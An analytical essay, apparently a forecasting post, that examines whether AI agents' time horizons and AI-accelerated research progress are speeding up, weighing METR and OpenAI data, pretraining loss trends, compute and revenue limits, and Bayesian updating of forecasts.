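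Naam lists three replies from critics, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to extrapolate from. This objection has some force. METR's 80% horizons have typically been between a fifth and a tenth of its 50% horizons, so its November figure of 27 hours at 50% suggests an 80% horizon of roughly 3 to 5 hours for the best public model, well below the 26.7 hours that Naam uses. That estimate is still about 13 to 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table. Replacing the ECI with METR's figures therefore narrows the gap, but it remains more than tenfold.

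Benchmarks offer little support for another reply, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, though Fable leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. Fable 5.2's 17-point lead on Epoch's staff work is better evidence that Anthropic's models are more useful in practice than their benchmark scores suggest. But even a large lead could not explain Naam's lower ratios, because they compare OpenAI's and Google's agents with those companies' own models.

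Naam is annoyed that Anthropic has not published comparable data. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of the task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The increase suggests rapid change, but the percentages cannot be converted into a success rate or a time horizon.

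The remaining reply is that some tasks that employees delegate are impossible. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that no longer exist, or for a fix to a method that cannot work, and METR tries to keep such tasks out of its suite. Impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. On METR's typical curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 5 hours succeeds on 80% of 1-hour tasks. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, the agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes. Its 80% horizon therefore falls by a factor of five, while its 50% horizon falls only to about 3 hours 20 minutes. If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would never exceed 80%.

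The 15% is invented, but a share that size could explain much of the gap Naam reports. It would not explain most of the gap at 50% success. It would also not explain the slower growth, because a constant share of impossible tasks reduces the horizon by the same proportion every month. Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of tasks an employer can delegate. But the ratios of 133 and 177 exaggerate the problem, because they combine reliability, the choice of index and the difference between companies in one number. A factor of about ten at 50% success is a better estimate of how much the horizon shrinks from METR's tasks to real research.

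Even that figure might mislead someone deciding whether to use agents. OpenAI counts a success only when nobody steps in, so an agent that does most of a four-hour task and then needs five minutes of correction counts as a failure, even though it saved the researcher almost four hours.

### How much faster people work with agents

Uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI than without it, includes this partial help. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer on those tasks, but afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools of the time used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was about an hour, so the slowdown is no guide to agents of late 2026. The developers' mistaken impression is still a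 good reason to be wary of self-reports, such as OpenAI's recent survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the design no longer worked well, because many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. On the tasks they did submit, developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. The true benefit was probably larger, because AI likely helped most on the missing tasks.

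Uplift lags behind benchmark scores partly because code that passes the tests may still need more work. METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, produced by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after METR adjusted for how often the same reviewers rejected human fixes that the projects had accepted. The agents had no chance to respond to the reviews, as a human contributor would, so the result doesn't establish a limit on what they could eventually have produced. It does show that the benchmark counts many fixes as successes that a person would still have to correct.

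METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of withheld tasks by comparing two AI models. Everyone in this pilot tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active work. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

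The difference is large for two models that Anthropic released only months apart, and it does not depend on anyone's impression of how useful AI is. But nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so the 1.8 cannot be compared with the 19% slowdown of 2025. The task is also checkable and has a clear goal, because a computer can time a script. The pilot is good evidence that a better model helps people do such work faster, but it does not show how much the model would help them choose what to work on.

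OpenAI's figures on agent activity are even harder to translate into progress. In October, its agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day for every researcher, 11 times the earlier level. That would be like giving each researcher almost six extra colleagues if an hour of agent work were as useful as an hour of human work, but the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment.

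### Is the gap narrowing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. METR's results on open-ended tasks did not surprise Kapoor, according to Newsroom America. One would expect reinforcement learning to produce a gap like this, because it may take months to find out whether a research direction works, and by then it's difficult to tell which decision was responsible.

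But performance on open-ended work is rising too. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, and Epoch has begun to automate its charts. OpenAI employees said in interviews that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. The interviewees work for the company that sells the product, and "helped to generate" could describe a large contribution or a small one.

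Cotra's milestones show uneven progress. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the video game Pokémon Red after months of play and about 112,000 steps. In June, Fable finished a similar game in around 50 hours. Agents also seemed close to making a coherent four-minute film from a paragraph of instructions. But Cotra was unsure whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party from start to finish, and thought a wedding for 100 guests was clearly beyond them. No step in planning a wedding is intellectually difficult, but the work involves months of dealing with people who reply late or change their terms, and one bad decision can spoil the result. Cotra also notes that the milestones favour AI because they had to be easy to specify.

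Performance on real research tasks is rising, but seems to be rising more slowly than on METR's tasks. By the rough calculation above, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks doubled about every five months between March and October 2026, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. The March horizon of 51 minutes is close to what Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved on METR's tasks 13 months earlier, in February 2025. The October horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes is close to that of o3, released 18 months earlier, in April 2025. On these figures, performance on real research work is falling further behind performance on the benchmark, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would expect. The estimate is fragile because it depends on two success rates at each date and on researchers delegating tasks of similar difficulty throughout.

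Even so, a horizon that doubles every five months grows more than fivefold in a year. For premise (3), that growth matters more than whether the horizon on the benchmark is growing even faster. The gains do seem to carry over to real technical work with a fairly definite result, though performance there is lower and improves later. The only evidence that agents are getting better at deciding what to work on and recognising whether it was worth doing comes from METR's verbal ratings and some interviews, and agents still mostly fail the direct tests. A Superhuman AI Researcher would need those abilities, and so would AI that could do most other skilled jobs.

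Employers may redesign jobs around the skills agents already have. Coey argues that existing jobs took shape before AI, and that companies have an incentive to make work less messy and easier to divide, so that agents can do sequences of tasks they handle reliably from start to finish. For example, a research group could write every request as a precise specification with its own tests and leave the choice of projects to a few people. The group would get much more out of the same agents, but its success would be poor evidence of human-level AI, because people would have removed the hardest parts of the job before the agents started.

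## Can the causes of the faster progress continue?

If the time horizon on real research tasks keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach today's benchmark level in about a year and a half. Premise (4) is that such growth will last. Four causes could explain the faster progress: reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, more computation used for each answer, better pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) and AI that speeds up AI research. The first two probably explain most of the acceleration in 2024 and 2025, and neither can keep growing at its early pace. The other two became important later, which may be why the slowdown some people expected in 2026 had not clearly arrived by November.

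### Reinforcement learning and the catch-up argument

The main evidence that reinforcement learning helped cause the faster progress is timing. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% in October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models. The first is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, but a date estimated from so few models could easily be off by several months. Some observers also suspect that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software for a mid-2024 model. The gains were mostly in programming and mathematics, which also fits this explanation.

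According to the catch-up argument, this cause of faster progress was bound to weaken. Reinforcement learning at first used a tiny share of the computing power companies used for training, so a company could give it ten times as much by diverting a few per cent of its machines. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, the computing power it uses can grow only as fast as the total.

Suppose a company's total training computation doubles every six months, close to its historical growth of three- to fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of that total.

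| Month | Total computation | Reinforcement learning | Share | Growth over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | |
| 6 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 10× |
| 12 | 400 | 100 | 25% | 10× |
| 18 | 800 | 400 | 50% | 4× |
| 24 | 1,600 | 800 | 50% | 2× |

A third tenfold increase would take 1,000 units at month 18, more than the company has, so it stops at half. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning doubles the time horizon twice. The horizon then doubles every 3 months during the first year, every 5 months during the next half-year, and every 10 months after that. Agents keep their gains, but in retrospect the fast period looks like a level shift that took 18 months.

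Companies could also run short of suitable tasks. A model learns nothing from a problem it always solves, so a better model needs harder problems, each with a program to grade the answers. Learning from longer tasks also takes more computing power. An attempt that uses ten times as many tokens may still receive only one pass-or-fail reward, so the same computing power produces a tenth as many rewards.

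### Has the slowdown arrived?

Early in 2026, one forecaster used the catch-up argument to predict that growth would begin to slow that year and return in 2027 to the old pace of one doubling every seven months. Even with that slowdown, horizons would have remained roughly ten times longer than without the fast period, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months produce nearly seven doublings, compared with about three and a half at the old pace.

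METR's November 2026 estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months shows no sign of a return to seven months. A rougher comparison suggests slower growth. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, and the best public models reached 27 hours a year later, which is 2.3 doublings, or one every five months. The two figures come from different task suites, but they are still a reason not to treat 3.6 months as settled.

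Either way, growth remained faster than the old trend, though a year remains for it to return fully to that trend by the end of 2027, as forecast. Even if the catch-up argument is right about reinforcement learning, overall progress could stay fast if something else began to drive it.

### More computation for each answer

Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and sub-agents all use more computation on the same task. Epoch AI could not separate the effect of this extra computation from that of reinforcement learning, and in practice the two depend on each other. Reinforcement learning trains a model to use long reasoning, and a model that can't do so gains little from more computation.

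Toby Ord has argued that the recent gains came mainly from the extra computation models use for long chains of reasoning. If so, progress should slow sooner than it would under most other explanations, because a company pays for that computation on every task, rather than once, as it does for training.

Suppose an agent uses $2 of computation on a one-hour task, and each doubling of its horizon by this method requires four times as much computation per task. An eight-hour task then costs $128, or $16 for each hour of human work it replaces. A 64-hour task costs $8,192, or $128 an hour, which is more than many employers pay for skilled work. Falling prices help, and at the tenfold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, a fourfold increase in computation becomes affordable about every seven months. But part of that fall comes from better models, so it is not a wholly separate source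 of progress. Agents can keep using more computation per answer as its price falls, but their use can grow faster than the price falls only until customers decide that the answers cost too much.

### The return of pretraining

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. If that probability is 50%, the loss on the word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Averaging over all N tokens in the test text gives the loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity:

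L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so e^(−L) is the geometric mean of these probabilities, a measure of their typical size. The losses in this table come from OpenAI, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
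|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take five and a half months, compared with more than three years at the older rate.

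Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The company's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. So at OpenAI, at least, a second cause of progress became stronger at about the time when, according to the catch-up argument, the first should weaken.

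The sevenfold figure makes the change look more lasting than it may be, because the earlier rate is an average that includes this long standstill. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out little more than a year apart. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. OpenAI may have resumed something like its earlier pace after the standstill.

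gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a history that would explain such an interruption. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that it had not previously been able to put to good use. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw does not claim that this history is certainly right, but considers it the explanation that any other has to beat. If it is right, much of the acceleration is another catch-up, and it will end when OpenAI has used its backlog of ideas and spare machines.

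The break may also be partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. The token change seems an especially poor explanation for a break in 2026, since it happened two years earlier, though it could have hidden some progress in between.

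Other companies' losses cannot easily settle the matter. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and the company's loss has also fallen over time. But Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. This lowers the loss on each token. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, a loss of 1.0 for the first corresponds to 0.77 for the second. We can therefore learn from each company's trend but not from the difference between their loss levels.

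Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into better agents. Kaplan notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. The ECI shows no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss, and a sevenfold acceleration in loss has not produced anything close to a sevenfold acceleration in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers offered a hypothesis on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Under this hypothesis, a model with weaker pretraining could make up some of the difference by reasoning for longer, so capability scores might change less than loss.

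Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph redrawn with training computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis. That would give a much better indication of whether the loss can keep falling. Loss usually follows a power law in computation, so each further reduction of the same size requires multiplying computation by a larger factor than the last. If OpenAI got its recent gains mainly by using more machines, further gains will become steadily more expensive. Better methods could keep lowering the loss without that expense, and Pachocki thinks AI itself could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of them as soon as 2027.

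### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

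METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration, plausibly 1.3 to 3, applies to well-specified tasks. The main calculation uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that newer internal models raised it. Someone looking only at public models could still describe the history as a single step at Mythos with no change in pace.

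METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other factors 0.2. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks that factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025.

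Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted what it described as information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it disclosed where redacted material had mattered to them. That makes the assessment considerably better than a company's description of itself, but outsiders can't check the inference that AI caused the faster progress.

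*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers a rival explanation based only on public data. After METR's report appeared, nostalgebraist separated the ECI trend by company. Each company's models sped up only once, to about twice their earlier rate of improvement, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Coding agents were not good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's acceleration.

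This explanation fits one of METR's less prominent results. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4, which is expected if Anthropic was partly repeating a change that OpenAI had already made. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two other explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. As evidence against the first explanation, METR still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI after seeing internal data on reinforcement learning and on the computation used in each part of training. Those data should have revealed a large, late expansion of reinforcement learning.

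The most plausible account combines the two explanations. A delayed gain from reinforcement learning could explain much of the change in late 2025, when METR also thinks that factors other than AI assistance mattered more. AI assistance could then have become important during 2026. Even nostalgebraist's account doesn't imply that the faster pace will end soon, since it has OpenAI's progress speeding up in 2024 and then staying roughly linear at the higher rate.

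### Why faster researchers do not mean equally faster progress

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code to its software as before. In a July 2026 note on researcher uplift, METR (2026) works out what this might mean for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and code output rises by a factor M, then a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas gives:

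researcher uplift = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.83. The model assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of other work by writing more code, for example by testing many ideas instead of thinking hard about which to test. If they can't, the uplift is smaller. Someone who spends half of each week coding and the other half on work that every project requires can at most double their output, even if coding becomes instantaneous.

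The calculation also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Agents make it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and some of it will be worth little. In another note from July, METR (2026) warns that code production is hard to convert into research productivity. It cites self-reported gains of around fourfold from Anthropic staff using Mythos Preview and around twofold from its own work, and urges caution about both.

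Turning research output into better models takes experiments as well as researchers. If progress depended equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, and only labour rose, by a factor of 2.83, progress would speed up by the square root of 2.83, or about 1.7. That matches the figure implied by METR's estimates, but only by coincidence, because the equal weights are invented. The example shows how an eightfold increase in code and less than a doubling in the rate of progress could both be correct.

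Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines this chain as a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. METR's findings changed Davidson's view of the first link most, because about two years' worth of progress on the index had produced much more additional labour than expected. The findings provide less evidence about the second link. Progress at Anthropic doubled although growth in training computation did not speed up, which counts against the extreme view that extra researchers are almost useless without faster growth in computing power. But computing power might still limit progress to several times today's pace. Some methods may also show their value only in very large training runs, which would remain expensive however many automated researchers there were.

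Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much each step in capability speeds up research and how much more research the next step requires. Suppose each step makes research 20% faster. If the next step requires 10% more research than the last, it takes 1.1/1.2, or 92%, as long, and each later step is quicker still. If it requires 30% more, it takes 8% longer, and progress gradually slows even though AI does a growing share of the work. METR measured one increase in the rate of progress, which is compatible with either case. It foresaw no significant bottlenecks in the next twelve months, but was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson now thinks an accelerating loop is moderately more likely than he did before, but that it "could still go either way".

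Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems that do well on benchmarks may not raise a company's productivity much until it changes how it works. They propose tracking how researchers spend their time and how companies divide their spending between people and machines. These records would help separate the effect of AI assistance from other causes of faster progress without revealing training methods.

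### Must time horizons eventually grow faster than exponentially?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has argued that horizon growth will accelerate even without this feedback loop. If an AI could reliably do any task that takes a professional ten years, it should already have all the skills that long projects require. It would be strange if it still needed another two years of progress, at six months per doubling, to manage 160-year tasks. Each doubling should therefore become easier than the last, and Kokotajlo suggested as an example that each might take 10% less time.

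A small change of this kind has large effects later. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take D(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months. When r is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10D months, however many doublings there are. The table uses a starting horizon of 27 hours, a first doubling time of 3.6 months, and a year of 2,000 working hours.

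| Horizon reached | Each doubling takes 10% longer | All take the same time | Each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 29 months | 22 months | 17 months |
| 10 years | 53 months | 34 months | 23 months |
| 160 years | 95 months | 49 months | 27 months |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 36 months |

The choice has little effect on forecasts for the next year but a large effect on later ones. Kwa, writing for METR, notes that changing this parameter in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, but little data on how sharply.

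A common version of the argument is that human-level AI would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must bend upwards before it arrives. This is circular as a reason to expect human-level AI soon, because it assumes that human-level AI will arrive. Someone who doubts that the trend will bend can equally conclude that current methods will not reach human-level AI.

The premise that human-level AI would have an infinite horizon is also doubtful, because METR counts only successful human attempts when it measures a task's length. Andrew Wiles needed about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most excellent mathematicians would not have proved it even in seventy. An AI that failed at half of such problems might be as capable as any person and would still have a finite horizon. If human-level AI has a long but finite horizon, exponential growth at a constant rate could reach it.

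*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* avoids this difficulty by comparing agents' success rates with people's at each task length. It argues on theoretical and statistical grounds that horizons measured this way are growing hyperbolically, and so would become infinite at a finite date. The figure in the title is about 845,000 years, which shows how extreme horizons can become when they are measured against human success rates. The post acknowledges that horizons at a fixed success rate, like METR's, are probably growing exponentially, and most forecasts extrapolate from that kind of horizon.

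These objections don't apply to Kokotajlo's example about ten-year tasks, because it concerns skills rather than definitions. The example's weakness is that long tasks require consistency as well as skill. An agent that makes one fatal error in every 1,000 steps has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps. Halving its error rate doubles that to 1,386, and each further doubling requires halving the rate again. If random errors are the limiting factor, the hundredth hour of a project is no easier than the first, and there is no reason for doublings in task length to get quicker. Better planning or error correction could change this by letting agents recover from mistakes that used to be fatal.

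Experience with human workers may also be a poor guide to AI agents. An employer can learn a lot from a week-long trial because people who do well for a week usually do well for years. Agents can already pass many such trials without being able to do the job, so an AI with the skills for short tasks does not seem to automatically have the skills for long ones.

The measurements so far don't show doublings getting quicker, since each took about 3.7 months in 2025 and between 3.6 and five months in 2026. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the change would be hard to detect over such a short period, so Kokotajlo could still be right. For now, the prediction of faster-than-exponential growth depends on an argument about what agents will be like at horizons far longer than any METR has measured.

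### Computing power, money and research judgment

The four causes are not independent, because they all use the same supply of computing power. A company that uses more of it for experiments has less for training and for serving customers. If that supply stopped growing quickly, progress from reinforcement learning, longer answers and pretraining would all slow down, and automated researchers would have fewer machines to test their ideas on.

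Revenue has so far grown fast enough to support the expansion. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in the 2026 data then available. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total grew. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing so fast once it provides most of the revenue.

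Revenue cannot keep growing eightfold a year for long. Starting from a hypothetical $100 billion, it would reach $51 trillion in three years, well above the output of the American economy. Spending on computing power faces similar limits. By one rough estimate from 2025, a data centre that uses 5 gigawatts of power would cost about $200 billion, including its chips. At the same price, one five times as large would cost a single company $1 trillion. Cheaper chips would reduce that figure, but growth in computing power that looks affordable for another year or two becomes very hard to finance over five. Premise (4) is therefore much safer for a forecast about 2027 than for one about 2031.

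Companies might also slow down deliberately. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses partly to support a proposal for common limits, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan published Anthropic's in response but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. If companies adopted and kept to such limits, progress could slow even if every technical cause of the faster progress continued.

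Research judgment is the hardest constraint to assess. Agents mostly failed METR's and Epoch's direct tests of it. Automated coding also makes judgment more important, because a group that can run eight times as many experiments still has to choose which ones to run. If its ideas are no better than before, the group will mostly finish testing its good ones sooner.

But some research choices can be checked. Chan and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A developer can train a model to make such predictions by running the experiments and rewarding correct answers. Pretraining is especially well suited to this because a program can calculate the loss, and small experiments give early hints about the results of large ones. Automated research could therefore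 keep lowering the loss for some time without much human-like research taste. It would be much harder to find a method this way for teaching agents to plan a research programme or notice that a result is unimportant, because nobody has a comparable measure of success.

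## How much a jump should change a forecast

Someone who accepts that agents began to improve faster in 2024, and that the faster pace will last for a while, may still not know how far to bring forward a forecast of human-level AI. Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising probabilities when evidence arrives, offers a way to calculate this. The calculation is fairly easy for forecasts of time horizons but much less certain for human-level AI, because nobody knows what time horizon that would require.

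### Evidence and expectations

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another if the first made the evidence more probable. For two hypotheses, A and B, the rule is:

new odds of A = old odds of A × (probability of the evidence under A / probability of the evidence under B)

The likelihood ratio of two hypotheses, A and B, is the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. Suppose a forecaster thinks A and B are equally likely, then sees evidence that is three times as probable if A is true as if B is true. The odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so the probability of A rises from 50% to 75%. If the evidence were equally probable under both hypotheses, the forecast would not change, however impressive the evidence was.

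A gain that the forecaster already expected therefore has little effect. Someone who was 95% sure of A (odds of 19:1) becomes only 98% sure on the same evidence. Two people who agree about how good a new agent is can still change their forecasts by very different amounts.

One finding can also change related beliefs by different amounts. Davidson treats METR's report on Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson adds that people who doubt that AI caused the recent speed-up still need another explanation for it. If AI contributed little, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which is also a reason to forecast faster progress. That reason is weaker if the extra progress was a one-off catch-up.

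### Seven months or four?

Suppose a forecaster thinks time horizons are equally likely to be doubling every seven months or every four. Over eight months, they would double 1.1 times at the slower rate and twice at the faster one. The best agent's measured horizon then doubles 2.3 times, growing about fivefold. The horizon grew at a similar rate between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, doubling 2.4 times in nine months.

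The result is nearer to the fast prediction, but measurement error could have produced it under either hypothesis. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s doublings, the likelihood ratio is:

e^[((2.3 − 1.14)² − (2.3 − 2)²) / (2s²)]

If the measurement error is one doubling, the likelihood ratio is 1.9, which raises the probability of the fast hypothesis from 50% to 65%. If the error is half a doubling, the ratio is 12 and the probability rises to 92%. METR's confidence intervals imply an error of about one doubling for Opus 4.6 and half a doubling for Opus 4.5. The same measured gain is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from Opus 4.6, the newer and more capable model. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

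The 2.3 doublings are the difference between two estimates, each with its own error. If those errors were independent, the difference would be less certain than either estimate, but errors that the two estimates share partly cancel. If each estimate has error s and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the error of the difference is s√(2(1 − ρ)). The figures above assume a correlation of 0.5, which makes this error equal to s. The table gives the final probability of the fast hypothesis for other correlations.

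| Correlation between the errors | Error of one doubling | Error of half a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 99.8% |

Kwa, writing for METR, says that error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" than those for single models, which suggests a correlation slightly above 0.5 between the models' errors. However, a mistake in the lengths of only the longest tasks would not cancel out in a comparison.

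The starting probabilities matter too. A forecaster who gave the fast hypothesis only a 20% chance would raise that to 32% with the larger error and 75% with the smaller one.

The 92% also depends on there being only two hypotheses. A third could be a level shift, in which horizons gained one extra doubling but otherwise kept doubling every seven months. This predicts 2.1 doublings over the same period. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely and the error is half a doubling, the level shift ends up with a probability of 51%, the fast trend 45% and the unchanged slow trend 4%. The forecaster can then be confident that something changed, but not which change it was. After another eight months, the level shift predicts a total of 3.3 doublings and the fast trend predicts 4, so later releases would gradually make the two easier to tell apart.

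Lifland and colleagues run a model many times with different assumptions, then keep only the simulated histories that match what has happened. In November 2026 they kept those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which was how they interpreted METR's Anthropic report. Even their most aggressive forecaster's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later, because the two figures together implied slower growth than in most of the histories they had kept.

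This is Bayesian updating, but it is risky when the observation was so improbable, because the new forecast depends on a few unusual simulations and the surprise may mean that the model itself is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model and came to no strong conclusions.

### From one hour to one month

The type of jump matters as much as its size. A working month is about 167 hours, so an agent with a 1-hour horizon needs 7.4 doublings to reach a one-month horizon. That takes 52 months if each doubling takes seven months and 30 if each takes four. A one-off fourfold increase in the horizon supplies two of the doublings immediately, and the remaining 5.4 take 38 months at the seven-month rate.

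| Growth from a 1-hour horizon | Months to a one-month horizon | Months to a one-year horizon (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 52 | 77 |
| Fourfold level shift, then every 7 months | 38 | 63 |
| Every 4 months for two years, then every 7 | 34 | 59 |
| Every 4 months throughout | 30 | 44 |

The level shift brings every target forward by the same 14 months. The lasting change of rate brings a one-month horizon forward by 22 months and a one-year horizon forward by 33. But for almost 19 months after the change, the level shift gives the longer horizon, so the hypothesis that matters less in the long run can produce the more dramatic graph.

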